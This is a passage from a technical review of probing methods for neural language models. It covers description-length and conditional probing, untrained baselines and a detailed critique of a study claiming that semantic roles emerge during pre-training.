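where $q_b(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $B_b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ of hidden state $h_j$. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step.

Suppose 16 words have four possible tags and the sender transmits them in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The first block takes $4 \times 2 = 8$ bits. If the hidden states group the tags well, the probe might give each correct tag a probability of 1/2 in the second block and 0.9 in the third. These blocks would take 4 bits and about 1.2 bits, for a total of 13.2. If the hidden states group the tags badly, the probe might still give each tag a probability of 1/4 in the second block and reach 1/2 for the correct tag only in the third. Each of these blocks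 would take 8 bits, for a total of 24. Both probes might become equally accurate with more data, but the code is longer for the one that learned more slowly. Reducing the number of training labels, as Zhang and Bowman did, shows the same difference at one or two points on the learning curve.

The researchers first tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, this probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the code for the random tags was 302 kilobits long, compared with 173 for the real ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across five random seeds, the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers always had the shorter code, but which layer was more accurate sometimes changed.

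A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and gave similar results. It also removes units the probe does not need. On ELMo's second LSTM layer, the probe for real tags kept 75 and 41 units in its hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 308 and 481.

The researchers then compared ELMo with the randomised copy described earlier, which keeps the trained embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent and online code length in kilobits for the embeddings, the first random LSTM layer and the first trained one. The last column gives the random layer's reduction in code length from the embeddings as a share of the trained layer's reduction.

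| Property | Accuracy: embeddings / random / trained | Code length: embeddings / random / trained | Share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 | 62% |
| Dependency labels | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 | 68% |
| Named entities | 92.3 / 93.5 / 95.0 | 40 / 35 / 27 | 38% |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 | 12% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 | 9% |

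For part of speech, accuracy is only 2.1 points lower on the random network than on the trained one, while the code is 53% longer. But the error rate also nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, so code length adds little to the comparison. It is more informative for semantic roles, where the random layer achieved 3.3 points of the trained layer's 10.8-point accuracy improvement over the embeddings, but only 9% of its saving in bits. Random mixing of context helped with roles, but mostly after the probe had received many labels.

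For part of speech and dependency labels, the random layer achieved more than half of the saving. An untrained network can therefore make a good deal of syntax easier to learn, even under this stricter measure, so a short code on a trained model is not enough to show emergence.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, question whether description length is necessary. For a simple class of probes with $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, they note, the cost of the probe is approximately

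$$K^* \approx \frac{p}{2}\log n.$$

This does not depend on the hidden states, so it is the same for a trained and a random model. Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that ordinary probes should therefore be enough on large datasets. However, the approximation holds for large $n$, and the online code also includes the probe's performance on the first small blocks. The probes in the ELMo experiments were also not linear. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their argument is not a general criticism of the method.

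### What a layer adds to the embeddings

Probing studies often subtract the score of a baseline representation, such as the token embeddings, from the score of the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues formalise the baseline as a control function, which reduces a contextual hidden state to a vector for the word alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the control-function criterion and selectivity have very similar errors when both are measured in cross-entropy. In its experiments on English, French and Spanish, the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy mattered about as much as the choice of criterion. The rank correlation between the two criteria in their original forms was 0.09 to 0.16, and the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion was 0.06 to 0.18.

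Subtracting the baseline can give misleading results if a layer loses information that the embeddings contain. For example, suppose embeddings alone give the right tag for 90% of words, and a layer encodes the tag only for the other 10%, such as "run" used as a noun. A probe on this layer would score far below 90%, so the subtraction would give a negative number even though the layer encodes the tags that the embeddings miss.

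Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the probe both. With $B$ for the embedding, $h$ for the hidden state and square brackets for placing vectors end to end, they measure

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The vector of zeros keeps the inputs the same size. In the example, the first probe could reach nearly 100%, and the layer would get credit for the missing 10 points. If performance is the negative log loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information, which is what $h$ adds for this family of probes once $B$ is available:

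$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, h).$$

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing with linear probes to test whether ELMo's first LSTM layer really contains more information about part of speech than the second, as the selectivity results had led researchers to ask. With simple subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits to the embeddings and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the first layer's apparent advantage therefore came from preserving what was already in the embeddings. For dependency labels, the first layer's advantage fell from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

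In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly what the embeddings already provide, and that the rest remains decodable much deeper in the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Conditioning on the embeddings probably matters in more recent models too, because *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* finds that the decodability of token identity varies strongly with depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

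Conditional probing separates the contribution of the embeddings from that of the blocks, as a definition of emergence like Griffiths and Musolesi's requires. But random mixing of the embeddings can still produce a positive result. In the description-length experiments, adding a random LSTM layer over the same trained embeddings raised part-of-speech accuracy from 91.3% to 95.7%, so that layer would probably also have a positive conditional score.

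### Shortcuts in the test sets

Memorisation helps a probe only when items in the test set also appear in the training set, as they do in many datasets. If "Google" appears in both sets and always has the label "organisation", a probe can label it correctly without any useful information about its context. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets for properties of words and phrases, and found that memorisation could solve 97.1% of test items for part of speech in the Penn Treebank, but 32.1% for semantic roles in another corpus and 3.4% in a dataset of relations between nouns. The Penn Treebank figure may include some words with several tags, since Zhang and Bowman's lookup table tagged only 89.9% of words correctly.

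They then removed these items from the test sets and compared pre-trained BERT with a copy with entirely random weights. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the top layer before and after filtering. The scores before filtering are calculated from the relative drops they report.

| Property | Pre-trained | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.8 → 83.3 | 66.0 → 24.8 | 30.7 → 58.5 |
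| Named entities | 92.9 → 88.0 | 50.7 → 35.8 | 42.2 → 52.1 |
| Semantic roles | 73.3 → 67.8 | 51.0 → 44.5 | 22.3 → 23.3 |
| Whether two words have a dependency | 68.9 → 64.5 | 66.3 → 63.1 | 2.6 → 1.3 |

The random model depended much more on repeated items for part of speech and named entities than the trained model did. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that shortcuts in the data largely explain why trained and random models often score alike. Their results support this for some properties, but with linear probes the gaps between the two models were already large before filtering, and filtering hardly changed the gap for semantic roles.

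The gap in the last row is probably small because the probe was linear and received the average of the two words' vectors. It could only add a score for one word to a score for the other, so it could not test whether the two belonged together. A probe with a hidden layer reached 86.7% on the filtered items with pre-trained BERT and 80.1% with the random copy.

Filtering makes memorised labels much less useful, but it does not isolate the effect of the transformer blocks. The random BERT also lacked trained embeddings, which help a probe classify words absent from its training data. Some of the 58.5-point gap for part of speech could therefore come from the embeddings alone. The filtered set is also unusual, since it contains only about 3% of the original test words by the researchers' count.

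### Which confounds need an untrained network

Control tasks and filtered test sets account for labels that the probe memorises for individual words. They are less effective against memorised combinations, such as "the" followed by "run", because control tasks assign labels to single words and filtering removes only exact repeats of the probed word or phrase. Conditional probing accounts for information already in the embeddings, and description length captures differences that disappear once a probe has many labelled examples.

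None of these controls tests whether random blocks would have been enough. Selectivity measures how far a probe relies on memorising words, and a probe may rely little on memorisation for reasons unrelated to pre-training. For example, a probe for whether a word comes first in its sentence would probably score close to 100% on an untrained model that adds position vectors to its embeddings. The random labels of a control task would be harder for the probe, so its selectivity would be high even though the model had learned nothing.

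To support a claim of emergence, researchers therefore have to apply these controls to an untrained network as well. For ELMo, doing so made the benefit of training clearer, since the gap in selectivity was 10.8 points where the gap in accuracy was 0.3. Conditional probing combines with an untrained baseline particularly easily. If both networks have the same trained embeddings $B$, the term $\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$ cancels, and the difference between their conditional scores is

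$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h_{\mathrm{trained}}]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; h_{\mathrm{random}}]).$$

A researcher only has to append the embeddings to the hidden states of both networks before training the probes. This also avoids a problem with the geographical probes on Pythia, where trained blocks could beat random ones just by damaging the embeddings less. Both probes now receive the original embeddings, so a remaining gap is more likely to reflect what the trained blocks add.

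## Probing without adapting the embeddings

In their semantic-role study, Griffiths and Musolesi trained the token embeddings along with their main "frozen" probe, so its score partly reflects adaptation to the task. In a stricter version with nearly all the embeddings fixed, their largest model's gap over the untrained baseline fell from 18.6 points to 3.6.

### The semantic-role experiment

Griffiths and Musolesi pre-trained four GPT-2-style transformers on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. The models have 0.4, 3.2, 18.9 and 56.7 million weights outside the embeddings. The smallest has two layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, and the largest has eight layers and 768-dimensional hidden states.

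They tested semantic roles with a dataset called QA-SRL, which asks questions about the verbs in a sentence. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the question "Who took a walk?" asks for the agent and "Where did someone take a walk?" for the location. The model receives the question, a separator token and the sentence, and the probe has to mark where the answer starts and ends. The probe consists of two vectors, which give each token $t$ of the sentence a start score and an end score:

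$$s_t = h_t^\top w_{\mathrm{start}}, \qquad e_t = h_t^\top w_{\mathrm{end}}.$$

The results are F1 scores for the overlap between the selected words and the correct answer. A probe can score in the twenties on this task without any information about roles. For example, if a sentence has 20 words and the answer has four, selecting the whole sentence gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of 33%.

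There are three conditions. Full fine-tuning trains every weight on QA-SRL. The "frozen linear probe" trains the token embeddings and the two probe vectors, while the blocks and position vectors keep their pre-trained values. The random baseline trains the same parts but fixes the blocks at random weights.

According to the paper's captions, only the answer head trains in the frozen condition, but the embeddings also train and have far more weights. The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the embedding table of the largest model contains about 23 million weights, compared with 1,536 in the two probe vectors. In the smallest model, the table makes up almost nine tenths of all the weights.

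Griffiths and Musolesi trained the embeddings because the separator, which comes from BERT's tokeniser, never served as a separator in the text they used to pre-train their models. They argue that with a fully frozen table, the models could not parse the input, so a low score might reflect the unfamiliar format rather than missing information about roles. This concern is reasonable, but it justifies training only the separator's embedding, not all 30,000. They could perhaps have avoided the problem by dropping the separator, since the questions already end with a question mark.

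### A growing gap and a falling score

The table gives the mean F1 in per cent over five seeds, and the gaps are those the paper reports. The column headings give the number of weights outside the embeddings.

| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks, embeddings trained | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pre-trained blocks, embeddings trained | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
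| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Gap over the random baseline | 12.1 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Normalised emergence score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The normalised emergence score in the last row expresses the gap as a share of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieves:

$$E = \frac{F1_{\mathrm{frozen}} - F1_{\mathrm{random}}}{F1_{\mathrm{full}} - F1_{\mathrm{random}}}.$$

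For the largest model, this is

$$E = \frac{44.7 - 26.1}{65.8 - 26.1} = \frac{18.6}{39.7} \approx 0.47.$$

The score falls with size even though the gap grows, because full fine-tuning improves faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the numerator rises by about half, from 12.1 to 18.6, while the denominator almost doubles, from 20.4 to 39.7. Pre-training therefore contributes more points in larger models but a smaller share of what fine-tuning can reach.

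This makes $E$ an awkward measure of emergence, and the raw gap is easier to interpret. If better settings had raised the fully fine-tuned score of the largest model to 75%, $E$ would have dropped to 0.38 with no change in the pre-trained model or the probe. The fully fine-tuned score also does not measure what pre-training left in the model, since fine-tuning changes the blocks a great deal. Griffiths and Musolesi used a similarity index with a maximum of 1 to compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and it fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deepest layers.

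### Training only the separator

In an appendix, Griffiths and Musolesi repeat the comparison with every token embedding fixed except the separator's. This leaves 2,304 trainable parameters in the largest model, including those in the two probe vectors.

| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Untrained model | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
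| Gap | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The gap is statistically significant in the two larger models ($p = 0.004$ and $p = 0.002$) but not in the two smaller ones. The paper doesn't compute a normalised score for this test, but its figures for the largest model give $(31.6 - 28.0)/(65.8 - 28.0) \approx 0.10$, about a fifth of the original 0.47.

Comparing the two tables shows that about four fifths of the original 18.6-point gap between the largest pre-trained model and the untrained model appeared only when the embeddings could adapt to the task. Training all the token embeddings raised the pre-trained model's score by 13.1 points, from 31.6 to 44.7, and lowered the untrained model's score by 1.9 points, from 28.0 to 26.1. The other 3.6 points of the gap were present without this training. For the smallest model, the entire gap appeared only when the embeddings were trained. The pre-trained models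 gained a similar amount at every size, between 11.7 and 13.1 points.

Griffiths and Musolesi acknowledge that their main condition combines emergence with embedding adaptation. They attribute the null results in the two smaller models to a bottleneck, because one trainable token has to direct the whole computation through only two or four blocks. They may be right. Hsu and Lai proved that enough suitable input vectors can make even a random transformer compute a wide range of functions, but a single separator vector can do much less. If the test is too weak to detect role information in the small models, however, it doesn't support the claim of emergence in those models.

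The 3.6-point gap in the largest model probably overstates how much the blocks contribute on this test. The untrained model has random embeddings as well as random blocks, so some of the gap may come from the pre-trained embeddings. In multilingual BERT, the embeddings accounted for more than a quarter of the gap in the earlier experiments. The study does not test a network with pre-trained embeddings and random blocks, which would separate the two effects. This is the most important missing comparison because the study defines emergence in terms of the blocks alone.

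The five seeds also cover only part of the uncertainty, because they vary the training on QA-SRL, while each size has a single pre-trained model. The p-values are therefore evidence that the gap would recur if the probe were retrained on the same model, but not that it would recur in a model pre-trained from different starting weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pre-training runs to the five existing ones for Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. Training was highly consistent across these runs, though some were outliers. A second pre-training run would thus probably have given Griffiths and Musolesi similar results, but their trend with size is based on four pre-training runs.

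### How trained embeddings change frozen attention

Freezing the attention weights does not freeze the attention pattern. In each attention head, the score that decides how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the head. Freezing the blocks fixes the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but in the first layer, the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ come from the token embeddings and position vectors. If training moves the embedding of "who" and those of words for people, it can make words for people attend more to "who". Such changes then pass to every later layer.

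*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, by Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas, shows how much a transformer can learn with its blocks frozen at random weights. They used two-layer transformers with hidden states of 1,024 numbers and trained only the token embeddings, position vectors and output layer. The first task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. In the lookup task, the model was given up to 30 pairs of markers and values, followed by one of the markers, and had to return that marker's value. The other two tasks were adding ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of brackets was balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy in per cent over ten random networks.

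| Task | Only the output layer trained | Token embeddings also trained | Position vectors also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Lookup | 17.7 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3 | 48.5 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |

The first column of results is in effect a linear probe on a fully frozen, untrained network. The second resembles Griffiths and Musolesi's random baseline, which trains the token embeddings but not the position vectors. On the lookup task, training the token embeddings raised accuracy from 17.7% to 98.5%. The task depends on relations between tokens, since the right value is the one that follows the marker. In a network with all the embeddings trained and the blocks untrained, one head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer linked the final marker to the matching value.

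Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A wide random network already performs many computations on different low-dimensional parts of its hidden states. Training the embeddings moves the inputs into a part where the network happens to compute what the task requires. This works best for computations that need few dimensions. When the researchers trained the embeddings of random networks to imitate small target transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32.

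Random blocks did much worse at storing arbitrary facts and modelling language. Of 262,144 random associations, a network with random blocks memorised 4.5%, and a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, the random network with 512-dimensional hidden states had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. The random network did about as well as a fully trained network with only 32 dimensions, though much of the text the random network generated was grammatical.

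Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, at random values and trained everything else. Their model scored 97% on a similar lookup task, compared with 100% for a standard transformer. When they replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that ignored the input, accuracy fell to 11%. The attention pattern evidently has to depend on the tokens, but the weights that compute it can be random.

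### Why did training the embeddings help only the pre-trained models?

Training the embeddings did not help Griffiths and Musolesi's untrained networks, which is surprising given Zhong and Andreas's results. Pre-trained blocks may respond better to adapted inputs than untrained blocks do, or the untrained baseline may have been weaker than it should have been.

There is good evidence that pre-trained blocks are easier to adapt than random ones, even to data unrelated to their training. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers and trained new input and output layers, together with the position vectors and normalisation weights. With pre-trained layers, the model recognised 98.0% of handwritten digits and 68.2% of small photographs, compared with 91.7% and 61.7% with random layers. It also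 classified proteins better. GPT-2 cannot have learned from its training text what a handwritten 7 looks like in pixels, so the gap must reflect something more general about how the layers process sequences.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) reports a larger difference for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. A simulated robot using one frozen layer of this model succeeded at a manipulation task in 60% of attempts, averaged over three runs with the pre-trained layer, one of which failed completely. With a layer of random weights, it succeeded in about 1% of attempts.

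If Griffiths and Musolesi's models behaved in the same way, the 18.6-point gap would still be an effect of pre-training, but it would not show that the blocks already represented semantic roles. Training on the labelled examples could have adjusted the embeddings so that general-purpose blocks could perform a new task, as training on the labelled digits did for GPT-2. Or the blocks may have already represented roles, and training may have mainly adapted the embeddings to the unfamiliar format of a question followed by a sentence. The F1 scores are compatible with both explanations.

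The largest untrained model scored 1.9 points lower when all its embeddings were trainable than when only the separator embedding was, which suggests that the baseline is weak. The model could have matched its separator-only score of 28.0 by leaving the other embeddings at their starting values, so the drop must come from the training process. Either the optimiser found a worse solution or the model overfitted, which is easy with 23 million trainable embedding weights. Scores for two of the three smaller untrained models dropped by about as much.

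The learning rate may be part of the problem. Griffiths and Musolesi list a single rate, 0.001, for the frozen probe at all four sizes. Lu and colleagues used the same rate for nearly all their tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of these tasks with a wide range of rates in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. On handwritten digits, the network with random layers improved from 91.7% to 98.0%, which reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 0.5. On a harder image task, where the model receives one pixel at a time, the gap grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. Tuning could therefore widen or narrow the semantic-role gap.

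The random weights themselves may also have put the baseline at a disadvantage:

- **Scale.** When Lu and colleagues gave the random weights the same mean and standard deviation in each layer as the pre-trained ones, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 97.2% on digits and from 75.8% to 100% on recalling strings of bits. On photographs it fell from 61.7% to 56.5%.
- **Position vectors.** Fixing these at random values limited Zhong and Andreas's networks to 48.5% on ten-digit addition, and the role baseline fixes them too.
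- **Depth.** With random blocks and trained embeddings, Dong and colleagues reached 100% on ten-digit addition with two layers but only 23.5% with eight, the depth of Griffiths and Musolesi's largest model. They attribute the drop to hidden states that become too similar. The smallest model in the role study has only two layers, but it is narrow, and random blocks need width.

A better baseline would probably narrow the gap but not close it. To close it, the untrained model would have to rise from 26% to 45%, and the experiment with children's stories suggests that random blocks remain far behind on natural language even after extensive training of the embeddings.

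Adaptation can also hide a contribution of pre-training. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer on a task of evaluating nested list operations, the pre-trained model scored 33% and the random one 17%, a gap of about 16 points. When they also trained the input layer, position vectors and normalisation weights, the random model benefited more and the gap shrank to about 4 points. A gap measured with adapted embeddings can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap without adaptation, so it cannot be used as a substitute.

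### The argument from word order

Griffiths and Musolesi also credit the frozen blocks because embeddings alone cannot distinguish "The dog bit the child" from "The child bit the dog". They are right about this pair, but in most sentences the words already suggest who did what.

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, tested how often people can identify the agent of a clause from its words without grammatical cues. They took the subject, verb and object of real sentences, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the words and asked people which noun was the agent. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural classifier reached a median accuracy of 87% on a similar task across 30 languages. The researchers conclude that speakers need grammar to identify the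 agent in at most 10 to 15% of such clauses.

A single word's embedding contains less information than these participants had, since they could consider both nouns and the verb together. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes with a small hidden layer to distinguish subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2, starting with the word embeddings before the model adds position. These embeddings were enough to classify most nouns correctly. For the rest, such as inanimate subjects, probes on the early layers mostly gave the wrong answer, and accuracy improved only gradually over the first half of the network. Average accuracy over all nouns was high at every layer, which concealed this difference.

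The questions in QA-SRL may reveal even more about the answers. Answers to "when" and "where" questions are expressions such as "yesterday" or "in the park", and training can mark the embeddings of these words as likely answers. Attention must still carry the question word to the sentence, but the lookup experiment shows that random attention can carry such information once the embeddings have adapted.

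A more direct test uses sentences in which the words alone suggest the wrong answer. Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subjects and objects of real sentences, as in "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, their probes classified the nouns correctly both before and after the swap. The two versions contain the same words, so the probes must have used information about order. Approximate position was not enough. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, probes trained and tested on them were close to chance on the nouns whose embeddings were misleading.

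Griffiths and Musolesi's setup would suit this test well. Their models process text from left to right, so when the question "Who bit someone?" comes first, the hidden state of "dog" is the same in "The dog bit the child" and "The dog was bitten by the child". The probe can answer correctly for both sentences only if it scores "child" higher than "dog" in the passive sentence and lower in the active one. If pre-trained blocks outperformed random ones on such pairs, with the same fixed embeddings, that would be much stronger evidence of emergence than outperforming them on ordinary questions.

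### Removing role-selective neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also used principal component analysis to find individual neurons in the feed-forward layers that respond to particular roles. They set these neurons' weights to zero in the pre-trained model, then fine-tuned the model and measured its F1 on the corresponding role. Removing the "agent" neurons lowered F1 for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Removing the "time" neurons lowered F1 for times by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every size. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models but interfere as models grow, while time neurons remain important.

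These results rest on very few examples. The percentages match whole numbers of correct answers in a set of 500 questions, 104 about agents and 41 about times. If those counts are right, the effects for time neurons amount to one or two answers each. The models also did very badly on this set before any neurons were removed, with an overall F1 of 2.2 to 7.6%. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

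The replications on GPT-2 and Pythia are more reliable because they used five seeds each and random neurons as a control. The researchers removed neurons after training the probe and did not retrain it. The drop for agents was 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 and 0.8 in the larger one. In Pythia, it was 8.3 points in the smallest model and close to zero in the largest. These results support the claim that agent neurons matter less in larger models, but not the claim that they interfere.

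Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the change as a shift towards more distributed representations. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) instead describes compact mechanisms for semantic roles that partly carry over between model sizes and architectures. Neither description shows how much of the structure comes from pre-training. Even in a random network, some neurons would respond more to agents than to other roles, if only because agents tend to be particular kinds of words in particular positions.

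### Layer probes and their missing baseline

Griffiths and Musolesi trained semantic-role probes on separate layers of the pre-trained models, using 500 labelled examples and leaving the blocks and all embeddings unchanged. These are the only semantic-role probes in the study that involve no adaptation. F1 ranged from 10 to 26% across layers and model sizes. Griffiths and Musolesi then repeated the probes after training the embeddings on the task, and treated the difference in scores as the effect of adaptation.

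They take the first set of scores as confirmation that emergence occurs "even at small scales". But by their own definition, the main evidence for emergence is a gap over an untrained network, and they report no untrained network probed in the same way. Without that comparison, the scores show only that some information about the answers is decodable. Untrained networks reached 24 to 28% in the study's other experiments. That range isn't directly comparable, because the training procedures differ, but it shows that random weights can produce scores of this size. These probes therefore cannot make up for the separator-only test's null results in the two smaller models.

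The missing comparison would take little extra work, since the researchers already had untrained networks with the same architectures. They also probed the layers of GPT-2 and of three Pythia models. The best F1 was 31.2% in GPT-2 small and 35.1% in GPT-2 medium. The Pythia models' initial weights are public.

The same gap in the evidence affects their probes of intermediate checkpoints. They saved the four models during pre-training and probed every fifth epoch. An epoch here is one round of training on a set number of text samples. F1 levelled off within the first 10 to 20 epochs, though the largest model was still improving slowly when training stopped at epoch 131. At the end, the best layer of each model scored 17.2, 22.5, 26.3 and 30.8%, from the smallest model to the largest.

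Throughout pre-training, the embedding layer scored about 10 points below the blocks, so the blocks made the answers easier to decode. Random blocks might do so too, because they also carry information from the question to the words of the sentence. The paper's text gives no score for step 0, when the blocks were still random. A score close to 10% at that step would show that the models learned something about roles quickly to reach the early plateau, while a score close to 20% would mean that most of the plateau came from the architecture and the probe's training.

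## Probing checkpoints during pre-training

Some open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, have public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pre-training. A researcher can train the same probe on each checkpoint, starting at step 0. The weights at step 0 still have their random initial values, so that checkpoint serves as an untrained baseline for the later ones.

If $s(t)$ is the probe's score at step $t$, the gap over the untrained baseline is $s(t) - s(0)$. Measuring this gap requires a score at step 0. Only the weights differ between checkpoints, so a rise well beyond the usual variation between random seeds shows that pre-training made the property easier to decode. As with any untrained baseline, the researcher has to tune the probe's penalty separately for each checkpoint. The rise could come from changes in the embeddings, the blocks, or both, since both are random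 at step 0.

### Early checkpoint studies

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM on Wikipedia and examined it after each of 50 passes through the text. Their probes, which had a hidden layer, gave similar scores throughout, even though the model's predictions and hidden states changed considerably. They concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying how models learn. Instead, they measured how strongly the model's hidden states correlated with those of separate networks trained to predict linguistic labels. By this measure, the model learned part of speech early and the topic of the text later.

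In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated RoBERTa's pre-training and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Linear probes for linguistic properties made 97% of their total improvement in the first fifth of training. Most tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, which used the model's own predictions instead of a probe, took more than half of training to get that close to their best scores. The difference in method probably does not explain the difference in speed, because grammar tests without a probe also got that close fairly early, at 36% of training. In a pilot study, probes with a hidden layer sometimes scored almost as high on the untrained model as on any later checkpoint, so their scores could not be used to track learning.

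Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, used linear probes for nine tasks on BERT models with five random seeds. Many scores were already close to their final values at the earliest public checkpoint, step 20,000, so the team trained their own models to cover the earlier steps. At step 0, macro-F1 was already above 60% for part of speech and for coreference, the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing. Most of the later improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 10,000 the models had processed 133 million tokens, fewer than Saphra and Lopez's model had before its first measurement. Saphra and Lopez's flat curves may therefore have begun after most of the rise.

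### Availability and native expression

Many studies date a model's abilities to the first checkpoint that answers correctly. *Learning to Read Out*, published in October 2026, compares this method with linear probing. A model's output layer is a matrix with a row of weights $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its row and the last hidden state, $h \cdot w_v$. Pre-training has to adjust these rows too, so a hidden state can contain the information needed for a correct answer before the output layer can produce one.

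The paper calls information *available* if a linear probe can decode it from the last hidden state, and *natively expressed* if the checkpoint's own output layer gives the correct answer a higher score than the alternative. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are" and the alternative is "is", so the information is natively expressed if

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) > 0.$$

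Native expression is the share of prompts that meet this condition. Availability is the probe's accuracy at classifying the subject as singular or plural. Chance is 50% for both.

The researchers measured both in Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A simple set of 320 prompts combines 20 subject nouns, in the singular and plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". The noun in the phrase is always singular, so it doesn't indicate whether the subject is singular or plural. A larger set of 2,000 prompts varies the verbs and the intervening nouns. No subject noun appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising which nouns are plural.

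Besides probing the model at step 0, the researchers trained probes on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers instead of hidden states. For the larger model on the simple prompts, both controls stayed near chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56%. The table gives the main results in per cent.

| Model and prompts | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, final |
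|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, simple | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-1B, varied | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |

At step 512, after 0.4% of pre-training, probes could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, while the models' verb choices were at chance. By step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for 80% of the simple prompts. The full gap appears at only one checkpoint in this series, so its duration is uncertain. The gap does not appear for reflexive pronouns, as in "Katherine can't help herself". For these, the probe on Pythia-6.9B was still at 63% at step 512, and then the probe and the output improved together.

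The rise from about chance to over 90% is good evidence that pre-training made grammatical number decodable, but some of the rise may come from the trained embeddings. Probing a model with the embeddings from step 512 and the blocks from step 0 would show how much the trained blocks add.

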